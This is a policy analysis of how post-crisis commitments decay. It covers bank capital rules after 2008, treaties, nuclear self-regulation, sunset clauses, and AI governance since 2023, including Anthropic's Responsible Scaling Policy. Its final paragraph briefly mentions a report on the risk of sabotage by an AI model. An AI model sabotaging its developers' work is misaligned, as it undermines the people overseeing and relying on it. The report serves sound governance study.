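### What governments promised after the 2008 crash

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, governments spent enormous sums to keep other banks from failing. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington that November. In April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate reform. In September 2009 they promised higher capital standards, limits on bonuses that encouraged risk-taking, and central clearing of standard derivatives to make one trader's failure less likely to ruin others.

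Capital is money from a bank's shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses. A bank with assets of 100 billion and capital of 4 billion is insolvent if its assets lose 5 per cent of their value, but it would survive the same loss with capital of 10 billion. Regulators usually measure capital against risk-weighted assets, which count a safe government bond for less than a risky loan.

The Basel Committee, where bank regulators set common standards, published Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman failed. Basel III raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent, with a further surcharge for the largest banks. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board publish reviews of which countries are late in adopting the rules, but neither can force a country to comply.

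Most of the early standards took effect. The last part, agreed in 2017 and known as the "endgame", limits how far banks can reduce their requirements by using their own risk models. It was due in 2022, but the United States has yet to adopt it. One large country's delay can also hold back others that were ready to comply. The European Union applied most of the endgame in 2025 but postponed the rules on trading risks to 2027, partly so that its banks would not face stricter rules than American competitors.

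The U.S. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act required stress tests for large banks, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. It also created a consumer protection bureau and, through the Volcker Rule, limited banks' trading for their own profit. The act told regulators to curb bonuses that reward reckless risks. The regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but never adopted them, and another attempt in 2024 stalled.

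### The 2018 rollback and the bank failures of 2023

Dodd-Frank had applied its stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), the Columbia law professor John Coffee estimated that the change released about two dozen banks from the stricter supervision. He warned that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crash, would have fallen within the newly exempted size range.

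Silicon Valley Bank was in that range too. In 2015 its chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold. By the end of 2022 the bank had about $209 billion in assets, much of it in long-term bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. Over 90 per cent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May.

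The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, then its own supervisors, who were slow to see the problems and to make the bank fix them. It also found that the changes it made after the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervision less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and would have had to act.

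Michelle Bowman, who now leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, blames the bank's failure on supervision and management. In *Modernizing financial regulation*, she notes that supervisors had dozens of unresolved findings at the bank and still did not deal with its main risks. Her criticism is fair, but the rollback still shares the blame, because the 2023 review identified the new policy as one cause of the weak supervision. However, the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time assumed falling interest rates, so testing the bank more often might have missed its biggest danger. The rollback probably made the failure more likely without being enough to cause it.

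### Bank capital rules in 2026

The 2023 bank failures briefly reversed the direction of policy. That July, regulators proposed Basel III endgame rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 16 per cent, and in 2024 they outlined a version with a 9 per cent increase for the very biggest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks campaigned publicly against the rules, including with advertisements during televised football. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association and 15 other business groups urged regulators to loosen the rules to make credit cheaper.

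Regulators appointed by President Trump then replaced the proposals. The table gives the main changes.

| American rule | Change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio for the largest banks | From 5 per cent of assets to 3 per cent plus half of a bank's surcharge | In force since April |
| Optional leverage ratio for small banks | From 9 to 8 per cent | Final since April |
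| Stress tests | Results averaged over two years, with yearly public comment on models | Final since September |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | Average falls from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent | Vote expected in December |
| Basel endgame | Raises large banks' requirement by 1.6 per cent | Vote expected in December |

The endgame rule alone would slightly increase required capital, but the other changes would more than cancel that increase. The Congressional Research Service calculates in *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) that the whole set, as proposed, would reduce required capital by 5.6 to 7.9 per cent, depending on the type of bank. Schroeder reports in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026) that Bowman expects the remaining vote this month. Michael Barr, her predecessor, voted against the March proposals and called the reductions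 "unnecessary and unwise", according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

A large bank that had to hold $100 billion of capital in 2025 would have to hold about $94 billion. That is a reduction, but the largest American banks' best-quality capital had risen from about 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 13 per cent by 2025. Eighteen years after Lehman failed, most of this increase remains, as the ratchet effect would predict. The rules on bonuses never came into force.

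### Coffee's regulatory sine curve

Coffee explains the retreat by arguing that a crisis changes who has influence only temporarily. He calls the resulting rise and fall in regulation the "regulatory sine curve". He set out this explanation before the 2018 law, in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012). It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

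Suppose a looser rule saves ten banks $5 billion a year and costs 125 million households the same amount in expected losses from future crises. Each bank gains $500 million and can easily justify hiring lobbyists. Each household loses $40, so hardly anyone will spend a day opposing the change. After a crash, public anger makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise voters, and a strict law passes. When the anger fades, the banks still have their lobbyists. Regulators write weak rules under the law and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually the legislature becomes willing to cut the law back.

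Coffee adds that preventing a financial crisis is a "political orphan". Even pension funds and unions, which might be expected to defend strict rules, may side with the banks because looser rules mean more lending and perhaps more jobs. This adds to Downs's account of fading attention, in which he describes why the public loses interest but says less about who keeps working on the issue afterwards.

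The theory is of little help in predicting when a particular rule will weaken, because the delay in Coffee's examples ranges from eight years to about a hundred. Britain's Parliament did not repeal the Bubble Act of 1720 until 1825, American securities laws lasted about half a century with little change, and Congress cut back Dodd-Frank after eight years. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash had more vivid villains, whose misconduct the new laws plainly addressed, and that Europe retreated more slowly than America after 2008 because no single party can take control of its institutions in one election.

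Lobbying is only part of the explanation. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, compared American rules for banks and asset managers between 2008 and 2018. Their strictness varied between the two industries and over time, which James attributes to regulators' beliefs about the purpose of regulation and to concerns about reputation. The 2026 changes fit that account as well as they fit Coffee's, because they followed the appointment of officials who already believed the rules were too strict.

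### Was the rollback a correction?

Some of the loosening of bank rules written after the 2008 crash was probably justified. Legislators write crisis laws quickly, while they are angry and poorly informed about what the rules will cost. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano traces the act's expensive implementation to its political origins. Elsewhere she has proposed that such laws should expire unless Congress renews them after studying their effects. Capital also costs banks more than borrowed money, so lower capital requirements could make loans cheaper, though they also make failures more likely.

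Coffee concedes that $50 billion was probably too low a threshold for strict supervision, and that an auditing rule passed after the Enron scandal cost small companies too much. He argues that such mistakes get corrected quickly because the companies they hurt have a strong reason to complain. Nobody has as strong a reason to complain when a rule is too weak. Expiry dates would make this imbalance worse, since the industry could end a rule just by blocking its renewal, as opponents of the American chemical security programme did.

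It can be hard to tell whether loosening a rule corrects a mistake or is a concession to the industry. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Dodd-Frank Act is named after, had already said publicly that its $50 billion threshold was too low when he joined the board of Signature Bank in June 2015. He still supported raising it while he was a paid director of the bank, which had about $110 billion in assets when it failed.

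### Why nuclear operators police each other and banks do not

A utility that cuts corners on safety saves a little money and puts every other nuclear company at risk. After Fukushima, Germany closed all its reactors, although German operators had no part in causing the accident. A well-run company therefore has a selfish reason to inspect a badly run one.

One bank's failure can also hurt others, as the runs of March 2023 showed. But governments and central banks absorb much of the damage, and strong banks can gain from a rival's failure. In 2023, worried customers moved their deposits to the largest banks, and JPMorgan bought First Republic. Banks did have to repay the deposit insurance fund more than $16 billion for rescuing uninsured depositors, but the charge came after the failures and gave no bank a right to inspect other banks.

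The timing of rewards also differs for banks, because a bank that holds less capital can pay more to shareholders this year, while the loss may come a decade later, under other managers. A bank that holds back while its rivals expand may lose business and staff to them. Unlike DuPont, the large banks had no replacement product to sell once strict rules took effect.

Before the Federal Reserve existed, members of the New York Clearing House policed each other. They examined each other's books and could expel a bank they distrusted. During panics they issued joint certificates, and all of them were liable if one member could not pay. This suggests that shared liability matters more in getting firms to police each other than anything peculiar to nuclear engineering.

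Competition may also matter. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could pass the cost of INPO on to their customers and had no reason to hide good methods from each other. INPO survived when electricity markets became competitive in the 1990s, but by then its members had benefited from it for nearly 20 years. A start-up that needs to show investors a working reactor next year has less to lose if the industry has a bad reputation in 2040, so its incentives are closer to a bank's.

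## What separates arrangements that last from those that fade?

American nuclear operators have kept inspecting each other's plants for decades, partly because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Other arrangements lasted because, for example, they were set out in a permanent law or in a treaty that governments could easily tighten. Nearly all of these explanations fit some cases but not others.

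The table compares nine arrangements. "High" and "low" are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Source of money | Exit cost | Who benefits | Monitoring | Ability to adapt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health preparedness grants (PHEP) | Federal grant programme | Yearly appropriation | Low | Health departments, public | Covers activities, not capabilities | High | Survives with less than half its purchasing power |
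| International Health Regulations | Binding rules, no end date | No dedicated fund | Low | All countries | Mostly self-assessment | High | In force, slow compliance |
| US airport screening agency (TSA) | Statute, no end date | Yearly appropriation, passenger fees | High, as officials fear blame | Travellers, airlines | Government audits | High | Operating |
| US chemical plant security | Statute with sunset clause | Plants, yearly appropriation | Low | People near plants | Federal inspections | Moderate | Lapsed after 16 years |
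| Montreal Protocol | Treaty, no end date | Contributions on a set scale | High, through trade limits | Public, makers of substitutes | National reports, independent air samples | High | Stricter than in 1987 |
| INF Treaty | Treaty, no end date | National budgets | Low | Both sides, Europe | Inspections until 2001 | Low | Ended after 31 years |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Government agreement | Small national budgets | Low | Both governments | Test messages | High | No end announced |
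| Nuclear operators' institute (INPO) | Private membership | Members' fees | High, through insurance and peers | Plant owners, neighbours | Visits about every two years | High | Every utility still belongs |
| Bank capital rules after 2008 | Global standard, national rules | Banks | Low for governments | Depositors, taxpayers | Bank supervisors | High | Loosened, but stricter than before the crash |

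### Permanent laws and steady money

A law with no end date stays in force unless someone acts to end it. The TSA is still operating 25 years after the September 11 attacks, while the chemical security programme lapsed because the Senate did not vote to renew it. But having no end date gives little protection against a government that is determined to leave. The INF Treaty had no end date either, and it ended when a president gave notice of withdrawal. INPO has already lasted longer than that treaty did, even though no law requires utilities to belong.

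The clarity of a law may matter as well as its duration. *Temporal patterns in biosecurity-related regulation before and after Loper Bright* (2026) examined American rulemaking around a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to agencies when a law was unclear. Activity on gene synthesis, which relied on broad interpretations or non-binding guidance, fell by 87.5 per cent. Activity on nucleic acid screening, which had a clearer mandate, rose by 37.5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because a drop from eight documents to one would be enough to produce the 87.5 per cent fall. The two subjects also overlap, since screening is largely a check on who orders synthetic genes.

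Steady money seems to help too, as the contrast between the ozone treaty's fund and the Pandemic Fund suggests. PHEP is an exception, having survived for 24 years on yearly votes, but it may not be unusual. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) cites research showing that an American spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90 per cent would survive the decade. The risk is higher when the parties' strength in Congress has changed since the programme began. A programme that depends on yearly votes is therefore more likely to shrink than to disappear.

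### Who defends a reform after it passes?

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to reforms once the public has stopped watching. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed American reforms in six areas, most of which were meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organised groups. Kamarck, in *Reinventing Reform*, describes how they turned out:

- **Taxes:** in 1986 Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. By 2005 it had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid parts of the reform.
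- **Farm subsidies:** Congress cut them in 1996, but large subsidies had returned by 2002, after crop prices fell.
- **Medicare:** a 1988 law gave older people more cover and charged them for it. Congress repealed it about a year later.
- **Government purchasing:** simpler buying rules from the 1990s survived, but officials went back to concentrating on procedure and avoiding trouble.
- **Airlines:** Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, and the change lasted.
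- **Acid rain:** a system of tradable pollution permits outlasted the coalition that created it.

Patashnik concluded that a reform lasts when it breaks up the institutions that supported the old policy and gives new groups a reason to defend the new one. For example, Congress abolished the agency that had protected airlines from competition. Some older airlines went bankrupt or merged, and new ones built businesses that depended on open competition. By contrast, the tax reform left the lobbyists and the procedures for passing tax breaks in place. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, highlights what Patashnik calls "smothering", in which a reform formally remains in place while later policies defeat its purpose. Kelman accepted Patashnik's mixed verdict on the purchasing reforms despite having helped lead them.

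The ozone treaty fits this explanation, because chemical companies that had invested in substitutes stood to lose if rivals could still sell CFCs. Bank regulation also fits. In 2013 Patashnik and Zelizer warned that the Dodd-Frank Act had left the financial industry's influence intact and let regulators write most of the details, which gave lobbyists a second chance to influence the law. By that September regulators had missed 61 per cent of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Patashnik and Zelizer also expected the law's origins in a crisis to become a weakness, because opponents could say in better times that the country no longer needed it, and Congress did cut the law back in 2018.

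The repealed Medicare law is harder to explain this way, because it had millions of potential defenders. Older people with low incomes stood to gain the most, but many turned against it after opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the top premium of $800 a year. The law had also passed by a wide margin. Research cited by Patashnik and Zelizer finds that Congress is more likely to amend laws that passed against strong opposition, but the Medicare repeal shows that the lopsided votes common after a disaster may not protect a measure. The Clean Air Act is an exception in the other direction, since it has lasted even though its benefits are spread thinly across the whole public.

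The reforms Patashnik studied were all American, and most did not follow disasters. They are better evidence about how organised interests respond to a new law than about how fear fades.

### Exit costs and enforcement

Of the arrangements in the table that place heavy obligations on their members, the two most durable have high exit costs. A country that left the ozone treaty would face trade restrictions, and a utility that left INPO would struggle to insure its reactors. The hotline has lasted without any such penalty, because a government would gain almost nothing by ending it. High exit costs do not guarantee that members stay. Debre and Dijkstra quote the political scientist Paul Pierson, who wrote in 1996 that the costs of leaving the European Union had made exit "virtually unthinkable". The United Kingdom voted to leave 20 years later, but the Union survived and no other member has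 followed.

In a broader test, a 2022 review of research on treaties, Steven Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

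These results support the case for penalties, but they have limits. Poirier told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 of more than 250,000 treaties. To compare different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a statistic that depends on both the size of the effect and how precisely the study measured it. An average near zero can also hide a very successful treaty. *Lessons for COP30* cites the review as evidence that environmental treaties mostly fail, but treats the Montreal Protocol as a notable exception. Whether a treaty works is also a different question from whether it lasts, since a treaty that changes nothing may survive because nobody has a reason to leave it.

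Enforcement may also be associated with lasting agreements because governments accept penalties mainly in agreements they already intend to keep. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the penalty at random. In *No False Promises* (2017), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor surveyed 95 experienced American policymakers and lobbyists about a hypothetical trade agreement. Respondents were less willing to join if there was a 50 per cent chance that the United States would later break its commitments, but a formal penalty for breaking them did not increase this reluctance. If real negotiators think the same way, adding enforcement may deter fewer governments than expected. However, the respondents were all American, and their answers had no real consequences.

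### Monitoring and ability to adapt

Independent air samples helped to end the illegal production of CFC-11, but inspections did not save New START. The difference may be that China had reasons to act against its own foam makers once scientists had exposed them, whereas better information could not make the United States and Russia want the same limits. This would also explain why Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight and transparency alone.

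The ability to adapt has a similarly mixed record. Governments used the ozone treaty's adjustment clause to tighten its limits, but American regulators, who are free to revise capital rules, have loosened them. Debre and Dijkstra found that flexible treaties did not help organisations survive, with one partial exception. Organisations that could decide by majority vote were more likely to die than others at first, but after about ten years they were more likely to survive. Of the 60 in the sample, 12 had died, at an average age of about 15. A majority vote lets an organisation act despite one member's objection, which may matter more as members' interests diverge.

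Flexibility may work best alongside firm obligations. *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, by Faude and Abbott, compares the responses to the 2008 crash and to COVID-19. In 2008 the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization had binding rules and established powers, while governments could improvise through the G20 and agreements between central banks. In 2020 governments improvised again with a vaccine-sharing scheme, but there were few binding rules to stop rich countries from buying up the early supply. Faude and Abbott conclude that a system needs both kinds of institution. Two crises are weak evidence for this, especially since sharing scarce vaccines is harder than lending money. The ozone treaty combines both features, because its limits are binding but governments can adjust them.

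### What nine cases can prove

The table cannot show which feature matters most. Even if each of its six features were only high or low, there would be 64 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine. The features also tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol scores well on almost all of them, so its success cannot show which were necessary.

Hindsight may also affect the ratings. Anyone who knows that the TSA survived can find reasons abolishing it would have been costly. Most of the cases are well known, and the United States played a large part in nearly all of them.

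Exceptions are more informative than matches in a sample this small. The hotline has lasted without high exit costs, so cooperation does not require them to last. The INF Treaty ended even though it had no end date, so omitting one does not make a treaty safe. But even if all nine chosen cases matched the pattern, they could not show how many years a penalty or a permanent law adds.

### A simple model of when cooperation ends

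The following model illustrates how several of these explanations might work together. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has fitted it to the historical cases.

Suppose that people's estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster jumps to p0 after a crisis and then falls toward a settled level, f. After t years the perceived risk is

p(t) = f + (p0 − f)e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of decline. If the gap between perceived risk and f halves every two years, λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35.

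A government cooperates as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If cooperation costs $3 billion a year and would avert a loss of $100 billion, it is worthwhile when the perceived risk is above 3 per cent. This threshold, θ, is the annual cost divided by the loss averted. Setting p(t) equal to θ and solving for t gives the time at which cooperation ends:

t* = ln[(p0 − f) / (θ − f)] / λ

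The first row below uses a starting risk of 10 per cent, a settled level of 1 per cent, a half-life of two years and a threshold of 3 per cent. Each later row changes one number.

| Change | Cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 years |
| Perceived risk starts at 20 per cent | 6.5 years |
| Half-life is four years | 8.7 years |
| Perceived risk settles at 2 per cent | 6.0 years |
| Exit costs lower the threshold to 2 per cent | 6.3 years |
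| Threshold falls below 1 per cent | It does not end |

Doubling the initial alarm adds only about two years, because the extra fear fades as fast as the rest. In the example, an exit cost worth $1 billion a year also adds about two years, since the government then saves only $2 billion a year by leaving. If the exit cost were more than $2 billion a year, the government would never choose to leave, because perceived risk would settle above the threshold for leaving.

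The historical cases suggest several ways to keep perceived risk above the threshold. The hotline is so cheap that even a small perceived risk justifies it. Trade restrictions lower the threshold for the ozone treaty, and insurance does the same for INPO. Regular measurements of the ozone layer probably also keep perceived risk from falling too low. Something similar may have happened to New Yorkers just outside the official flood zone after Hurricane Sandy.

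The threshold can be too high, as with the Pandemic Fund, because a donor may count only the losses that its own citizens would avoid. If those losses are half of the $100 billion in the example, the threshold doubles to 6 per cent and cooperation ends after 1.7 years, even though the world would gain from continuing.

The level of fear needed to sustain an agreement can also rise after it begins. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties when it wanted weapons they banned, which had made complying a greater sacrifice. Cooperation can therefore end even if nobody has become less afraid.

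The model's single decision-maker is a serious simplification. Banks bear much of the cost of capital rules and have a higher threshold than the public, so the outcome depends on who has more influence. The model also leaves out new disasters, which would restart the decline. And it describes people's beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong. Stopping at a threshold of 3 per cent is sensible if the real risk is 2 per cent, but a mistake if it is 5 per cent.

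### The sunset clause dilemma

The basic argument for a sunset clause is that someone who doubts a crisis measure will still be needed in ten years may accept it for five. Research on treaties supports this. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested the argument on a random sample of agreements and found that governments chose limited terms more often when they were uncertain about the future and averse to risk, and less often when such terms were burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* adds that the legal and institutional setting also significantly influences the choice.

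The 1962 International Coffee Agreement shows how a limited term can make a deal possible. Exporting countries had to divide quotas, but Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries expected their production to grow. A permanent division would have been very hard to negotiate, so they agreed on a temporary one. The members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

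Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, uses the history of the coffee agreements to criticise studies that count every expired agreement as a failure. Each agreement ended, but cooperation continued for about 25 years. The agreements also required governments to change how they traded, whereas a permanent treaty can last because it requires very little. By the same reasoning, the end of New START would matter less if a new treaty had replaced it.

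The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a limited term, of 25 years, before its members made it permanent in 1995. Koremenos's *Loosening the ties that bind* (2001) presents it as an example of governments leaving themselves time to learn how an agreement works. In the paper's model, governments learn less from experience when events outside the agreement strongly affect the results, which makes a limited term less useful. This is a problem for disaster policy, because five years without a pandemic provide almost no evidence about whether preparedness works. A review after five years may therefore depend more on the political mood than on evidence.

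One argument for putting expiry dates on domestic laws passed after a crisis is that legislators write them in haste. *Regulating in the Dark* (Romano, 2013) adds that such laws are then hard to change even though markets keep changing. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law* calls the result a one-way ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules that legislators seldom remove. *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (Romano and Levin, 2021) develops the argument for expiry dates.

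Coffee's regulatory sine curve describes the opposite danger, that crisis laws become too weak. Both views can be right about different parts of the same law. The text of a statute is hard to repeal, so costly provisions can stay in force for years, while an industry can quietly win weaker rules and gentler enforcement. An expiry date would make it easier to remove costly provisions, but it would also worsen the weakening.

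Suppose, in the model, that the effort of passing any law, including a repeal, is equivalent to half a percentage point of perceived risk. With the original threshold of 3 per cent, legislators would renew an expiring law only if the perceived risk were above 3.5 per cent, and would repeal a permanent one only if it fell below 2.5 per cent. A law with a four-year sunset clause would lapse when people still put the risk at 3.25 per cent and thought the law worthwhile, which is Coffee's concern. A permanent law would last about 5.2 years, including almost a year after people had stopped thinking it worthwhile, which is Romano's concern.

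The effect of inaction under a sunset clause depends on what is due to expire. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it used a sunset clause to abolish the old regulator. Delay favoured the reform, because the regulator's supporters would have needed a new law to save it. The chemical security programme was itself due to expire, so delay worked against it.

A law can also require a review without setting an expiry date. Members of the ozone treaty must reassess its limits at least every four years, but the existing limits stay in force if they cannot agree on a change. Governments therefore have to look at new evidence, and one opponent cannot end the treaty by blocking a vote. A review requirement is less useful for winning over a government that fears being bound forever, because that government would need the others' consent to loosen the limits.

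## What has happened to the AI commitments made since 2023?

Few of the AI commitments made since 2023 are protected by a permanent law or a treaty. Most are presidential orders, joint declarations or company policies, which a single government or company can change without anyone else's consent.

The first wave of AI commitments followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot had about 100 million users within two months. The Option Space treats the release as an early warning shot. It was a mild one, because it made people notice how capable AI had become without causing a disaster. Its aftermath is therefore better evidence of how AI commitments weaken than of how long they would last after a serious AI incident.

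The table counts the months from each commitment to the first clear sign of weakening, if there was one.

| Commitment | Date | Legal form | Months until weakened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | September 2023 | Company policy | 13 (wider exception), 29 (pause pledge dropped) | Rewritten, still in use |
| US executive order | October 2023 | Presidential order | 15 | Revoked |
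| AI summits | November 2023 | Non-binding declarations | 15 | Continuing, with less on safety |
| British safety institute | November 2023 | Government body | Renamed after 15, not clearly weakened | Operating |
| US safety institute | November 2023 | Government body | Renamed after 19, not clearly weakened | Operating |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary pledge | 9 (missed deadline) | Partly kept |
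| EU rules for high-risk uses | August 2024 | EU law, no end date | 24 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2024 | EU law, no end date | Not weakened | In force |

No binding global agreement followed ChatGPT's release. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but its members had started work on it before ChatGPT appeared, and governments can exempt their national security work.

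### The American order and the two institutes

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Days later he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025).

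The order lasted almost 15 months, mostly because of when the next president took office. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal it, and a Democratic successor would probably have kept it. The repeal is evidence that presidential orders are easy to revoke, but not much evidence about whether officials had become less worried.

The safety institutes fared better. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or free speech. That June, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the new names as part of the "whiplash" that followed the first AI summit.

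A new name is weak evidence of decay, though. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI still tests models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements, and that this testing began under Biden. The institute signed its first agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. By June 2026 it also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CPO Magazine. By Gray's test of whether an organisation's activity is rising or falling, CAISI seems to be alive. It probably survived because the government still wanted to know whether a model could help hackers, even though it disliked the word "safety".

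### The summits and the Seoul commitments

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. A second summit met in Seoul in May 2024. The French hosts of the third, in Paris in February 2025, replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Chesterman reports that many attendees found it more like a trade show. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had "impact" in its title. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China.

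Participation roughly tripled while safety became a smaller part of the agenda. As with the Proliferation Security Initiative, a statement that requires little of its signatories is easy to endorse. Patashnik's term "smothering" partly fits, since the meetings continue but do less for their original purpose. However, the early initiatives left out most of the world. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and at least a hundred had joined none. Many of those countries care more about getting access to AI than about catastrophic risks, so a broader agenda may have been necessary to include them. The international panel of scientists that came out of Bletchley has kept its purpose of reviewing the evidence on AI risks, and it published its second full report in February 2026.

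In Seoul, 16 AI companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework was to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 12 companies had adopted such a framework by early 2026. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore missed the deadline by a year, and none faced a penalty.

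Some of what the companies promised has since become law. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Williams and Freund trace these laws to the companies' own policies. These developers can no longer drop their frameworks altogether, but they can still decide much of what to promise in them. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome, which could include these, but Congress has not done so.

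### The postponed European rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and ChatGPT's release led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The law firm Cooley explains that the law entered into force on 1 August 2024 but its obligations start at different times. Those for "high-risk" uses, such as analysing CVs, evaluating exams and assessing loan applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026.

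On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Euronews, 2025). The delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to take effect. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

One official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Companies would have struggled to comply without them, so one postponement is not clear evidence of decay. A second postponement in 2027 would be much stronger evidence, because standards bodies will have had another 16 months.

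The same amendment made other parts of the law stricter. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the law's basic approach as unchanged. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original schedule, according to Tech Jack Solutions. These rules include the Act's main provisions on catastrophic risk, so the delay affects job applicants and borrowers more than oversight of the most powerful models.

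The EU took eight months to postpone part of the AI Act and needed the agreement of both its Parliament and its member governments, while Trump revoked all of Biden's executive order on AI with one signature.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy linked levels of AI capability to safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before going further. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft. If safety work fell behind, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer.

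Anthropic's policy began to loosen well before the change that made headlines. The first version let the company relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". According to Williams and Freund, version 2.0, of October 2024, widened this exception to cover any case in which a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. That version also extended the time between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and admits it had missed one deadline by three days.

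Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It also turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds:** its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was either high or low.
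- **Politics:** it describes an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which the federal government had done little about AI safety.
- **Cost:** one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, a research organisation, judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

The first reason has some experimental support. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites games about climate change in which players had to invest together to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the danger point lay, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

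On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model could not yet fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold with a much higher one, and the timing invites suspicion. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, much like the one the old threshold would have required.

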